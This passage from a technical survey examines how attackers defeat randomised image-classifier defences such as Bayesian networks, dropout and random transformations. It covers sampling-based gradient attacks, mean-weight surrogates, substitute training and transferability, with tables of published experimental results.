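Däubener and Fischer explain the value of extra samples geometrically. They start with a classifier whose scores are linear in the input. Let $m$ be the margin by which the true class leads a rival under the inference samples, and let $g$ be minus the gradient of that margin, which points in the direction where the margin falls fastest. If $\alpha$ is the angle between $g$ and the attack $\delta$, the margin after the attack is

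$$m - \|g\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\alpha .$$

The label survives if this is positive for every rival. When $\cos\alpha$ is positive, that means

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{\|g\|\cos\alpha}.$$

When $\cos\alpha$ is zero or negative, the attack moves parallel to the boundary or away from it, so it fails at any length. The condition is exact for linear classifiers if both sets of samples classify the original input correctly.

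A large margin and a small gradient also protect ordinary networks, but the protection from the angle between $\delta$ and $g$ is specific to random ones. An attacker who knows a linear network can point $\delta$ along $g$ and get a cosine of 1, but against a random network, the gradient computed from the attack samples differs from $g$.

Däubener and Fischer have no exact formula for the expected angle. They conjecture that it grows with the variance of the gradient and shrinks as the mean gradient gets longer, and simulations with 1,000-dimensional Gaussian vectors agreed. A simple approximation shows why. Let $\mu$ be the mean gradient and $V$ the total variance of a single draw's gradient, summed over all pixels. Averaging $A$ attack samples reduces the variance to $V/A$, and averaging $I$ inference samples reduces it to $V/I$. In many dimensions, independent noise vectors are almost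 perpendicular to each other and to $\mu$, so

$$\cos\alpha \approx \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sqrt{(\|\mu\|^2+V/A)(\|\mu\|^2+V/I)}} .$$

As an illustration, take a mean gradient of length 1, a total variance of 10 and a margin of 0.6:

| Attack samples | Cosine with 1 inference sample | Cosine with 100 inference samples | Average slope along the attack | Attack length needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 1.99 |
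| 10 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| No limit | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The slope, $\|g\|\cos\alpha$, is the rate at which the margin falls as the perturbation gets longer. When the perturbation is limited to length 1, the attack typically fails with one attack sample and succeeds with ten. Going from 10 samples to 100 takes ten times as much computation and shortens the perturbation needed by only about a quarter.

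### Why the number of inference samples cancels out

The cosine depends heavily on the number of inference samples, but the slope doesn't. A defender who averages fewer draws gets a noisier gradient, which makes a larger angle with the attack. The noise also makes that gradient longer, and on average the two effects cancel. Because the attack and inference samples are independent,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|g\|\cos\alpha\big] = \mathbb{E}[g]\cdot\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|}\right],$$

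and $\mathbb{E}[g]$ is the mean gradient $\mu$ for any number of inference samples.

Däubener and Fischer also argue that even an attacker with unlimited samples can't fully overcome the randomness, because the cosine stays below 1. That is true relative to an attacker who knows the inference draws in advance. With one inference sample, such an attacker would get a slope of about 3.3 in the example. But the slope of 1.00 in the last row is already the steepest possible against an ordinary linear network with the same average output. In the linear case, then, the remaining randomness makes the result vary from run to run but doesn't raise the average margin after the attack.

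### Experiments on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10

Däubener and Fischer tested these predictions on several kinds of stochastic networks. For FashionMNIST they trained small networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, including a BNN and an "infinite mixture", which has the same architecture but a training objective that leaves more variance in its predictions. Others added Gaussian noise to the input. For CIFAR-10 they used large residual networks with Monte Carlo dropout. The main experiments used a one-step attack with an $\ell_2$ limit, and the defence averaged 100 inference samples.

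As the number of attack samples rose, every network became less accurate and the measured cosines increased. Extra samples stopped helping the attack much at different points. About five were enough against the network with a dropout rate of 0.3, while the BNN lost very little accuracy between 100 and 1,000. A further test on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, used an adversarially trained network with random weights added to its last layer. Its robust accuracy was 48.0% with one attack sample, 45.0% with five and 43.9% with ten, and the average cosine rose from 0.20 to 0.27.

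Under the approximation above, an attacker who wants 90% of the best possible slope needs roughly $4.3\,V/\|\mu\|^2$ samples, or 43 in the example. The average gradient lengths and variances that Däubener and Fischer report suggest about 12 samples for the BNN and 120 for the infinite mixture. The right number will vary from image to image, but a fixed count such as 10 can't suit every network.

The infinite mixture was also harder to attack, which fits the theory, since its gradients were about three times as noisy as the BNN's. Attacking the averaged logits worked better than the standard cross-entropy attack against the mixture, but not against the BNN. Some of the mixture's apparent robustness therefore also came from very confident predictions that left the cross-entropy loss with little gradient.

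The number of inference samples made little difference under attack, as the theory predicts. These results are for 100 attack samples:

| Network | Clean accuracy, 1 inference sample | Clean accuracy, 100 inference samples | Robust accuracy, 1 inference sample | Robust accuracy, 100 inference samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNN (FashionMNIST) | 83.0% | 85.2% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| Infinite mixture (FashionMNIST) | 79.2% | 85.7% | 44.7% | 48.0% |
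| Input noise, variance 0.1 (FashionMNIST) | 85.8% | 88.3% | 40.6% | 39.7% |
| Dropout rate 0.6 (CIFAR-10) | 92.7% | 93.7% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

The number of draws averaged can matter a great deal for a single image, as it did for the invented inputs A and B earlier. But averaging more draws makes some images more robust and others less, and these changes probably offset each other over a whole test set. The infinite mixture is an exception. Its accuracy under attack rose by about three points, though its clean accuracy rose by more than six.

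Real networks aren't linear, so Däubener and Fischer extend the condition to $L$-smooth classifiers, whose gradients change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The label is then certain to survive if

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{\|g\|\cos\alpha + \tfrac{L}{2}\|\delta\|},$$

or if the denominator is zero or negative. The extra term allows for the worst possible curvature between the original input and the attacked one. An attack that violates the condition may still fail.

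This guarantee is too cautious to be of much use. Smoothing the BNN with noise gave a known bound, $L \le 20$. The margin between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so with $L=20$ no attack longer than about 0.32 can meet the condition unless it points away from the boundary. The FashionMNIST comparisons used attacks of length 1.5. In the experiment, the share of images that met the condition fell towards zero as the attacks got longer. The linear condition guarantees nothing for these networks, but for short attacks it predicted their robust accuracy well on the 100 images tested.

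### When more steps replace more samples

PGD usually draws new samples at every step, so a 100-step attack with one sample per step uses 100 different networks. If the steps are small, the mean gradient hardly changes between steps, so the noise partly cancels over many steps. Däubener and Fischer found that 100-step PGD was stronger than the one-step attack with the same number of samples per step, and that using more samples per step helped further.

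Theory suggests that steps should be at least as valuable as samples. For smooth, convex problems, the error of gradient descent with noisy gradients shrinks roughly as

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

after $T$ well-chosen steps, a result that Sitawarin and colleagues cite to explain why noise slows their attack. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gradient estimate. Averaging $K$ samples divides $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{K}$, which turns the second term into $\sigma/\sqrt{KT}$. That term depends only on the total number of passes, while the first shrinks only with more steps.

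But PGD normally uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the step size matters. Suppose one pixel's gradient is normally distributed, with a positive mean one tenth of its standard deviation. A single draw has the right sign 54% of the time. With steps of $\varepsilon/10$, the pixel fluctuates widely and in the long run averages only half of the permitted change. With steps of $\varepsilon/100$, it averages 94% of the permitted change but takes about 1,200 steps to get there. An attacker who averages ten draws per step has the right sign 62% of the time and can reach the same 94% with steps of $\varepsilon/25$. That takes about 95 steps, or 950 passes, so the two methods need nearly the same amount of computation.

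This exchange works only if most draws have the same sign as the mean. Suppose nine draws in ten have a slope of $+1$ and the tenth has a slope of $-20$. The mean is $-1.1$, but an attacker with one draw per step moves the pixel up nine times out of ten, and extra steps don't help. With ten draws per step, the average is negative whenever at least one draw has a slope of $-20$, which happens 65% of the time.

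Gao and colleagues tested the effect of using fewer samples per step but more steps against a simple defence that rotates the image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. On 1,000 ImageNet images, attacks using 10 steps with 5 samples each and 50 steps with one sample each both succeeded every time. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, both succeeded 99.0% of the time.

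They then reran published attacks on five defences, reducing the samples to one per step and, where necessary, using smaller or more numerous steps:

| Defence | Original steps × samples | Original success | Steps with one sample | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
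| Discontinuous activations | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical test for adversarial inputs | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

For random cropping, the attack had to take much smaller steps, with the learning rate cut from 0.1 to 0.001. The network with discontinuous activations is deterministic. Its gradients were unreliable, so the original attack added noise to the input and averaged over that noise.

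Gao and colleagues conclude that most random defences have too little randomness to stop even plain PGD. Their result for stochastic activation pruning is weaker evidence than the others, because they reran the 2018 attack code with the settings that Dhillon and Carlini had already corrected. The resizing result is more convincing, and it means that an attack could break that defence without EOT or 30,000 passes.

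More samples did help when the noise was strong. On ImageNet, Gao and colleagues attacked networks that add Gaussian noise to the image and take a majority vote over 500 runs. The attack again had to produce a particular wrong label. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1), one sample per step worked well given enough steps. With 0.5, they compared two attacks that each used 1,000 passes. The one with 100 steps and 10 samples per step succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps and one sample. The convergence formula doesn't predict this advantage, which may be due to the loss of information in the signs.

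### Why defenders can't simply add more noise

A defender could try to make attacks require more computation by increasing the randomness, which makes the gradients noisier, but the network must still classify clean images correctly. Engineers therefore usually train it on randomly transformed images until the transformations hardly affect its answers. Gao and colleagues argue that this training also removes the protection.

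In a one-dimensional example, inputs from two classes follow normal distributions with means $-1$ and $+1$ and variance 1, and the attacker can move each input by 1. The defence adds random noise with mean 1 and variance 1 before classification.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct inputs that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| Noise added, no retraining | 71.1% | 70.4% |
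| Noise added, retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| Retrained, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% |

The survival rate counts only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack, so it rises when the added noise causes mistakes on clean inputs and falls as retraining and voting restore the clean accuracy. Multiplying clean accuracy by the survival rate gives the share of all inputs that remain correct under attack, which is 50% in every row. The noise therefore gives no net protection in this example.

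The same pattern appeared with real images. Gao and colleagues applied up to six random transformations from BaRT to Imagenette images. Training the network on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Attacks also became much more successful after such training with Gaussian noise, particularly those that aimed for a chosen label.

### Getting more from each sample

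Extra samples remove noise from the gradient but can't correct a systematic error. The original evaluation of BaRT had such an error because it used trained imitations of the defence's transformations to compute gradients. When Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt these imitations, each had an average squared error per pixel below 0.01, but an imitation with nearly the right output can still have a very inaccurate slope. The imitations had also been trained on original images, but during the attack they received images already altered by earlier transformations. The defence applied ten transformations in a row, so one bad slope could make the whole gradient inaccurate.

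With exact gradients, whether more samples helped depended on the attack. Sitawarin and colleagues ran 200 steps against their own tuned defence and varied the number of samples:

| Attack | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cross-entropy loss (the usual EOT) | 74.8% | 74.5% | 76.1% |
| Cross-entropy on averaged probabilities | 73.8% | 70.7% | 68.5% |
| Margin loss on averaged logits | 70.7% | 66.6% | 62.5% |
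| Margin loss, with extra weight on shortcut connections | 66.9% | 62.6% | 59.6% |

The figures are robust accuracies, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Quadrupling the computation used by the usual attack did not make it stronger. One likely reason is that the attack tries to increase the average of the samples' losses instead of the loss of their averaged output. The attack in the last row was stronger with 5 samples than the usual attack was with 20.

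An attacker can also reduce the noise by sharing some of the randomness among the copies of the image used in each step. The defence normally picks a new sequence of transformations for every copy. Sitawarin and colleagues instead used one random sequence for all copies in a step and varied only the other settings, such as the strength of each transformation. With this change alone, the usual EOT attack lowered accuracy to 51.4% instead of 70.8%. It also ran faster, because the computer could transform all the copies together. Each step's gradient is biased towards one sequence, but the sequence changes from step to step.

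The measured variance of the gradient signs fell only from 0.97 to 0.94, but this halved the ratio of noise to signal from about 32 to about 16. Each sign is $+1$ or $-1$, so its variance and the square of its mean add up to 1, and the squared mean therefore doubled from 0.03 to 0.06. An attacker would otherwise need twice as many samples to halve the ratio, although part of the stronger signal is specific to the shared sequence.

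The choice of loss probably contributed less to the improvement over the usual EOT baseline than it appeared to in the original comparison. In that comparison, every attack except the baseline used a shared sequence. When the baseline used one too, it did about as well as the attack with the margin loss and shortcut weighting but no momentum, which reached 51%.

### Randomised AutoAttack and recent defences

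Hill and colleagues noted in 2020 that evaluations of random defences typically used about 10 to 30 attack samples. AutoAttack's version for random networks is in this range, averaging 20 gradients at each step. It drops two of the four standard attacks, including the one that uses no gradients, and keeps two based on Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a margin loss rescaled so that multiplying all the logits by the same number doesn't change it. With the default of 100 steps, the two attacks together need up to 4,000 passes per image.

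Randomised AutoAttack is a convenient common test, but a defence that passes it may still be easy to break. Against the random transformations that Sitawarin and colleagues broke with their own attack, it left accuracy at 88.6%, an even worse result than standard AutoAttack's.

*DRIFT* shows how much a result can depend on the number of samples. The defence passes each image through one of four small learned filters, chosen at random, before an ordinary classifier labels it. Training pushes the gradients through the different filters to point in different directions, so that a change computed for one filter works poorly on the others. The paper's main tests used 40 steps with 5 samples. A separate test on a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, varied the number of samples:

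| Limit per pixel | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

At the perturbation limit of 4/255 used in the main tests, increasing the number of samples from 5 to 20 removed a third of the remaining accuracy, and accuracy was still falling at 20. The headline accuracy figures are therefore too high.

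If the choice among four filters is the only source of randomness, the attacker can compute the exact average gradient without random sampling by running the image through each filter once. This takes four passes per step, fewer than the five in the main tests. Five random draws miss at least one filter 77% of the time, ten draws 22% of the time, and twenty draws about 1% of the time. Even when all four filters appear, some are usually drawn more often than others. An attack using the exact average would probably reduce accuracy at 4/255 to 38.6% or lower, with a fifth as many passes as the 20-sample attack.

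In attacks on *oscillatory predictive learning*, the number of samples seems to be less of a problem than the gradients. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators and start each prediction in random positions. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then learns to classify, without any adversarial examples in training. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 86.8% on clean images and 76.6% under randomised AutoAttack with 20 samples and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

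Habibi and colleagues also ran PGD with 5 samples per step and 5 random restarts. Robust accuracy was 79.8% after 10 steps, 76.5% after 50 and 76.1% after 100. The 100-step attack used 2,500 passes per image and was slightly stronger than randomised AutoAttack. Since the last 50 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, running the same attack for longer would probably change little.

But adversarial examples computed on an ordinary ResNet-50, without sampling, lowered accuracy to 70.6%. A 100-step attack on that network needs 100 passes per restart. An attacker with full access to the random network should do at least as well, so the gradients AutoAttack used must have been poor, and its 76.6% figure overstates the network's robustness. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower that figure. They claimed a 5.3-point lead over earlier random defences under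 randomised AutoAttack, which is less than the 6.0 points that the ResNet-50 examples removed.

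## Can the attacker use a fixed copy of the network instead?

Sampled attacks are slow because they run many draws of the network at every step. An attacker can avoid this by choosing one deterministic network as a surrogate, attacking it with ordinary FGSM or PGD, and submitting the resulting input to the random network. This works if the surrogate's gradient points in roughly the same direction as the gradient of the random network's average output. A network with the average weights is usually a good surrogate when a BNN's weights cluster around a single set of values, but it can be a very bad one when the BNN consists of HMC samples.

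### Attacking the mean weights

Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, call their version of this attack MEAN. It has four steps:

1. Take the posterior mean $\bar w$ of every weight. Mean-field variational inference already stores these values.
2. Build an ordinary network with the same architecture and the weights $\bar w$.
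3. Take one FGSM step on that network to get a modified input $\tilde x$.
4. Submit $\tilde x$ to the BNN, which classifies it with its own random draws.

Engineers do much the same thing when they switch dropout off. At a dropout rate of 0.5, each unit is active half the time, so they halve its outgoing weights (or double its output during training) to keep the expected input to the next layer the same. Attacking a dropout network with dropout switched off therefore means attacking its mean weights.

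The mean-weight network doesn't compute the BNN's average output exactly. It would give the right average logits if the weights were independent and the network had no nonlinear activation functions, because the average of a product of independent weights is the product of their averages. For a smooth nonlinear network with independent weights of variance $\sigma_i^2$, the average is approximately

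$$\mathbb{E}[f(x,w)] \approx f(x,\bar w) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sigma_i^2\,\frac{\partial^2 f(x,\bar w)}{\partial w_i^2}.$$

MEAN omits the second term, which grows with the variance of the weights. This error is systematic, so taking more steps on the same surrogate doesn't reduce it.

### How well it worked

Däubener and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST with mean-field variational inference. They generated 1,000 adversarial examples at each of several perturbation limits between 0.05 and 0.25, and repeated every experiment 20 times. The BNN averaged 50 inference samples for each prediction. The networks were so confident that the true class's probability often rounded to 1, which left cross-entropy without a gradient. All the attacks therefore used a margin loss on the logits.

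The one-step attack on the mean weights was about as strong as a one-step attack with five posterior samples on MNIST and seven on FashionMNIST. It took much less time:

| Attack | MNIST, ms per batch | FashionMNIST, ms per batch |
|---|---|---|
| One step, mean weights | 88 | 107 |
| One step, 1 sample | 122 | 119 |
| One step, 5 samples | 366 | 504 |
| One step, 7 samples | 499 | 700 |
| Ten steps, 1 sample per step | 699 | 1,068 |
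| Ten steps, 2 samples per step | 1,521 | 2,100 |
| Ten steps, 15 samples per step | 8,507 | 14,771 |

At equal strength, MEAN was about four times as fast on MNIST and more than six times as fast on FashionMNIST. It was also stronger than ten-step PGD with one sample per step. PGD with two samples per step matched it on FashionMNIST and was stronger on MNIST, and PGD with more samples was stronger on both. An attacker who wants the strongest attack and can spare a few seconds per batch should still sample.

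A separate test on 1,000 MNIST images compared gradient signs with those of a reference gradient averaged over 100 samples. The mean-weight gradient had the same sign as the reference for about 70% of pixels, a better match than a gradient from ten samples. If the loss were equally sensitive to every pixel, a step with 70% of the signs right and 30% wrong would raise the loss 40% as much as a step with every sign right.

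Oddly, MEAN matched the reference more often than ten samples did but was only as strong as an attack with five. This may be because sampling noise mostly flips signs at pixels with small slopes, which matter little, while the surrogate's systematic error can also affect important pixels.

Däubener and colleagues also tried PGD on the mean-weight network, but the attack overfitted to that network and did worse against the BNN than a single step. Each extra step uses finer details of the mean-weight network's loss, which networks drawn from the BNN may not share. Sampled PGD avoids this problem by drawing new networks at every step.

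### Use in adversarial training

MEAN's speed is more useful to a defender, who has to generate new adversarial examples throughout adversarial training and may want to compare many network designs. Däubener and colleagues turned each training batch into adversarial examples with probability 0.3 and measured the total training time:

| Attack used in training | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
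| One step, mean weights | 134 s | 336 s |
| One step, 1 sample | 133 s | 341 s |
| Ten steps, 1 sample per step | 220 s | 650 s |
| Ten steps, 5 samples per step | 592 s | 1,871 s |
| Ten steps, 10 samples per step | 1,067 s | 3,549 s |

They then attacked the trained networks with ten-step PGD, using 5 or 15 samples per step. Only training on PGD with 5 or 10 samples per step gave consistently better robustness than training on MEAN. But on MNIST, training on MEAN was about eight times as fast as training on PGD with 10 samples per step, and on FashionMNIST it was more than ten times as fast.

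Däubener and colleagues suggest using MEAN to compare designs early in development, then training the final network on the strongest attack available. That seems sensible as long as the quick method ranks the designs in the same order as the slow one, but the experiment didn't test this.

### When the mean resembles none of the draws

The mean weights can fail completely if the posterior has more than one peak. Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units, and its score is

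$$f(x) = v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1\cdot x) + v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_2\cdot x),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A positive score means class 1. The posterior has two equally likely settings, which differ only in which hidden unit does which job:

| | $u_1$ | $v_1$ | $u_2$ | $v_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First setting | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Second setting | (0, 1) | −1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
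| Mean | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

For positive inputs, both settings compute $x_1 - x_2$. The input $(0.8,\ 0.5)$ has a score of 0.3 under either, and an attacker can get the exact gradient from a single sample. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, FGSM changes the input to $(0.6,\ 0.7)$, which has a score of $-0.1$, so every draw misclassifies it. But the mean-weight network returns zero for every input, so its gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the input.

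Real networks have the same symmetry. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged, so a layer with $d$ units has up to $d!$ equivalent weight settings. In *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry*, Xiao, Liu and Bamler (2024) measured the effect on MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 512 units. They compared three sources of weights and also tried reordering each sampled network's hidden units to match a reference network before averaging the weights.

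| Source of the weights | Accuracy of averaged predictions | Accuracy of the mean-weight network | After reordering the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 HMC samples | 98.43% | 28.06% | 92.25% |
| Five separately trained networks | 98.66% | 86.40% | 97.97% |
| Variational inference | 98.11% | 98.04% | – |

These are accuracies on clean images, and Xiao and colleagues didn't attack the networks. But a surrogate that misclassifies 72% of clean images is unlikely to provide useful gradients for attacking a BNN that gets 98% right. Reordering the units improves accuracy a lot, though the HMC mean is still six points less accurate than the averaged predictions.

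Variational inference avoids most of this problem because it usually fits a single-peaked distribution, and its measure of fit favours settling on one of the posterior's peaks. It can still settle between two peaks. In *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) fitted one Gaussian to an equal mixture of two, starting it exactly on one of them. If the two centres were less than about five standard deviations apart, the fitted Gaussian moved to the midpoint. They also show that equivalent peaks lie close together in wide networks with one hidden layer.

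Such a midpoint makes the BNN's predictions worse but doesn't necessarily protect it from MEAN, because the deployed network draws its weights from the same fitted Gaussian and the mean is still at the centre of the draws. But the Gaussian is wider than either original peak, so the draws differ more from the mean and the surrogate is less accurate.

### Freezing a few draws

An attacker who has HMC samples can pick $K$ of them once and average their outputs, rather than their weights, to get one deterministic network. Attack software that adjusts its step size by comparing losses between steps should then work properly, because the loss no longer changes at random.

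The drawback is that the sampling error is frozen too. Take the earlier example, in which the mean gradient had length 1 and a single draw's gradient had a total variance of 10. With ten frozen draws, the cosine between the attack direction and the mean gradient is about 0.71, however many steps the attacker takes. With ten new draws in each of 40 steps, the attack uses 400 draws in all, and the cosine of its overall direction rises to about 0.99. (This assumes that the mean gradient barely changes along the way and that the attacker keeps the size of each gradient entry as well as its sign.)

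The original tests of random resizing and padding in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* show how badly an attack can overfit. The attacker used either the classifier without the defence, one frozen resizing and padding pattern, or 21 frozen patterns. The table gives the accuracy of one network, Inception-v3, when the defence then chose new patterns at random:

| Attack | No defence in the surrogate | 1 frozen pattern | 21 frozen patterns |
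|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, limit 2 of 255 | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, limit 10 of 255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both take many steps, reduced the surrogates' own accuracy to about 1% or less. Against the random defence, they were far less effective than the one-step attack, FGSM. The paper attributes this to overfitting, but the two attacks also search for the smallest change that produces an error. They therefore stop just past the surrogate's decision boundary, where a slight shift of the image can restore the correct label. FGSM always uses the full perturbation allowed. Iterated attacks that do the same, such as PGD, might have transferred better.

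Adding the single centred pattern to the surrogate made almost no difference. Using 21 patterns improved every attack, but none was nearly as effective as the later EOT attack with fresh patterns.

When a defence adds noise to the input, the simplest fixed copy is the network without the noise. Attacking this copy can work better than sampling if the noise is weak. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) describes a system that detects unfamiliar images from their scores under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. PGD on the noise-free scoring function was a stronger attack than EOT. It reduced the detector's AUROC, which measures how well the detector separates familiar from unfamiliar images, to about 3 points below its value under EOT. The EOT attack used $N=5$, so more samples might have closed the gap.

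Fixed copies are also useful for checking a sampled attack. If a BNN appears robust even at a larger perturbation limit, Feng and colleagues recommend attacking a deterministic network with parameters from the posterior, or attacking several fixed samples. If this simpler attack does better, the sampled attack was faulty or poorly tuned. If it also fails, the attacker learns less, because the fixed copy may be a poor match for the BNN.

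### Training a substitute

An attacker who can't see the weights can train a new network to imitate the random one. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, assume that the attacker can submit inputs and read the logits but knows nothing about the defence. Their method works as follows:

1. Make several copies of the images to be attacked and add a different level of random noise to each copy.
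2. Submit all the noisy images to the target and record its logits.
3. Train an ordinary network to reproduce those logits, using the mean squared error as the loss.
4. Run an iterated attack on the substitute, test each result on the real target and keep the smallest change that works.

Training the substitute with squared error averages out the target's randomness, because the prediction with the lowest expected squared error for a given input is the target's average logit. The attacker doesn't have to query the same input repeatedly, since the substitute can average over many similar inputs.

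Adding noise to the training images lets the substitute learn how the logits change around each image. In a test on an ordinary MNIST network, adversarial examples needed an average change of Euclidean length 1.57 when the substitute was trained with noise and 3.10 when it was trained without noise. A white-box attack on the target needed 1.25.

Hashemi and colleagues then attacked random feature nullification, a defence that sets a random half of the pixels to zero before each prediction. They trained the substitute on 70,000 noisy images and attacked 100 MNIST images, changing each pixel by up to 0.25. For comparison, they ran an older attack that uses only the target's labels, starts with 150 images and takes a single FGSM step.

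| An attack succeeds if the target errs in | Stochastic substitute training | Label-only substitute |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 of 100 runs | 94% | 47% |
| More than 70 of 100 runs | 92% | 33% |
| More than 90 of 100 runs | 75% | 20% |

The comparison doesn't show how much the logits helped, because the new method also used far more queries and checked its progress on the target. With three restarts of 300 steps and 100 runs per check, the attack could need 90,000 predictions for one image. A white-box attacker could use EOT instead, since the pattern of deleted pixels doesn't depend on the image.

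Imitation worked less well against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generative model can produce, starting its search from random points. The attack succeeded on 80% of 15 images and took an average of 156 seconds per image. Hashemi and colleagues suspect that the generative model removed most of the added noise, so the logits hardly varied and the substitute had little to learn from. They had more success with a substitute trained on noisy images and their true labels, without querying the target. They then checked candidate images on the target during the attack, and fooled the defence three times in a row on each of 100 images.

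Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained an ordinary network to imitate a BNN and then attacked the imitation. They trained it on the training images, with each label replaced by the BNN's averaged class probabilities. They call this a form of BPDA, though their substitute replaces the BNN in the forward pass as well as the backward pass. On BNNs trained on MNIST with HMC, the attack was considerably stronger than five-step PGD with sampled gradients, which left accuracy at about 95%.

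That experiment doesn't show that imitation is generally better than sampling, because its sampled gradients were uninformative. On FashionMNIST, PGD was the strongest attack on every type of BNN except those trained with HMC. Feng and colleagues later used sampled PGD to reduce an HMC network's accuracy on MNIST to below 1%, although they allowed changes three times as large. A substitute is most useful when an attacker can't get good gradients from the BNN itself.

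### Starting a sampled attack from a fixed network

The attacker can also combine the two approaches by using the fixed network to find a good starting point and then sampling from there. Feng and colleagues did this with TransferPGD+, which they developed against a Monte Carlo dropout network that distinguishes cats from dogs, after running 40 steps of sampled PGD and noticing that the gradients were shrinking.

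TransferPGD+ first switches dropout off and attacks the resulting deterministic network. It then switches dropout back on and, starting from the image it has found, runs 40 more steps that target the network's uncertainty, with ten samples per step. The image must stay within 10/255 of the original throughout, so adding the first stage doesn't allow a larger total change.

A better starting point probably helps because the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes when a network is too confident. In a two-class network using standard 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the true class rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds the other by about 17. If the first stage lowers that probability to 0.6, the sampled gradients are usable again.

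TransferPGD+ reduced the dropout network's accuracy to 2%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. That figure is for the whole attack, so it doesn't show how much the starting point contributed. The first stage needs only one pass per step, compared with ten in the second, so it adds little computation.

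## When does an attack designed on one model work on another?

An attacker can compute an attack on a fixed copy of a random network, which either shares the network's weights or imitates its outputs. An attacker who can build neither kind of copy has to use a separately trained model, the surrogate, and hope that the attack also fools the target. Researchers have tested attacks computed on ordinary networks against random ones, and attacks computed on Bayesian networks against ordinary ones.

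### Transfer as agreement between gradients

The earlier rule for attack and inference samples also applies to two separate models. A small step along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss in proportion to the length of the target's gradient times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.2 is far above chance. Even then, the target's loss rises only a fifth as fast as it would along the target's own gradient.

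Suppose that every network trained for a task has a gradient made of a shared part $\mu$ of length 1 and an independent part with a total variance of 3. Two such networks have a cosine of about 0.25. If the attacker averages the gradients of $K$ surrogates, the shared part stays and the rest shrinks, so the target's loss rises with an average slope of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+3/K}} .$$

That is 0.50 for one surrogate, 0.79 for five and 0.91 for fifteen. This is why an input that fools many plausible models is more likely to fool an unseen one. The attack has to rely on what the models have in common, and the unseen model probably has that too.

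This only works if the target belongs to the same family as the surrogates. If the target's family has a shared gradient with the same length as $\mu$ but a cosine of 0.4 to it, the three slopes fall to 0.20, 0.32 and 0.37, and adding more surrogates cannot raise the slope above 0.40.

### From an ordinary network to a random one

*Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2018) tests two simple defences. The first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a trained network's weights at each prediction. The second trains a pool of networks from different starting points and picks one at random to answer each query. In this second case, the attacker has complete knowledge of one network in the pool.

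They used the Carlini–Wagner attack with a chosen wrong label. Its confidence setting is the lead that the wrong label's logit must have over all the others, so at zero the attack stops just past the decision boundary. These are the results for CIFAR-10, where the clean accuracy was about 84%:

| Attack confidence | Average length of the change | Accuracy of the attacked network | Accuracy with weight noise | Accuracy of a random network from a pool of 50 |
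|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.0% | 69.7% | 80.7% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.0% | 8.9% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 72.7% |
| 20 | 1.15 | 0.1% | 7.1% | 57.5% |

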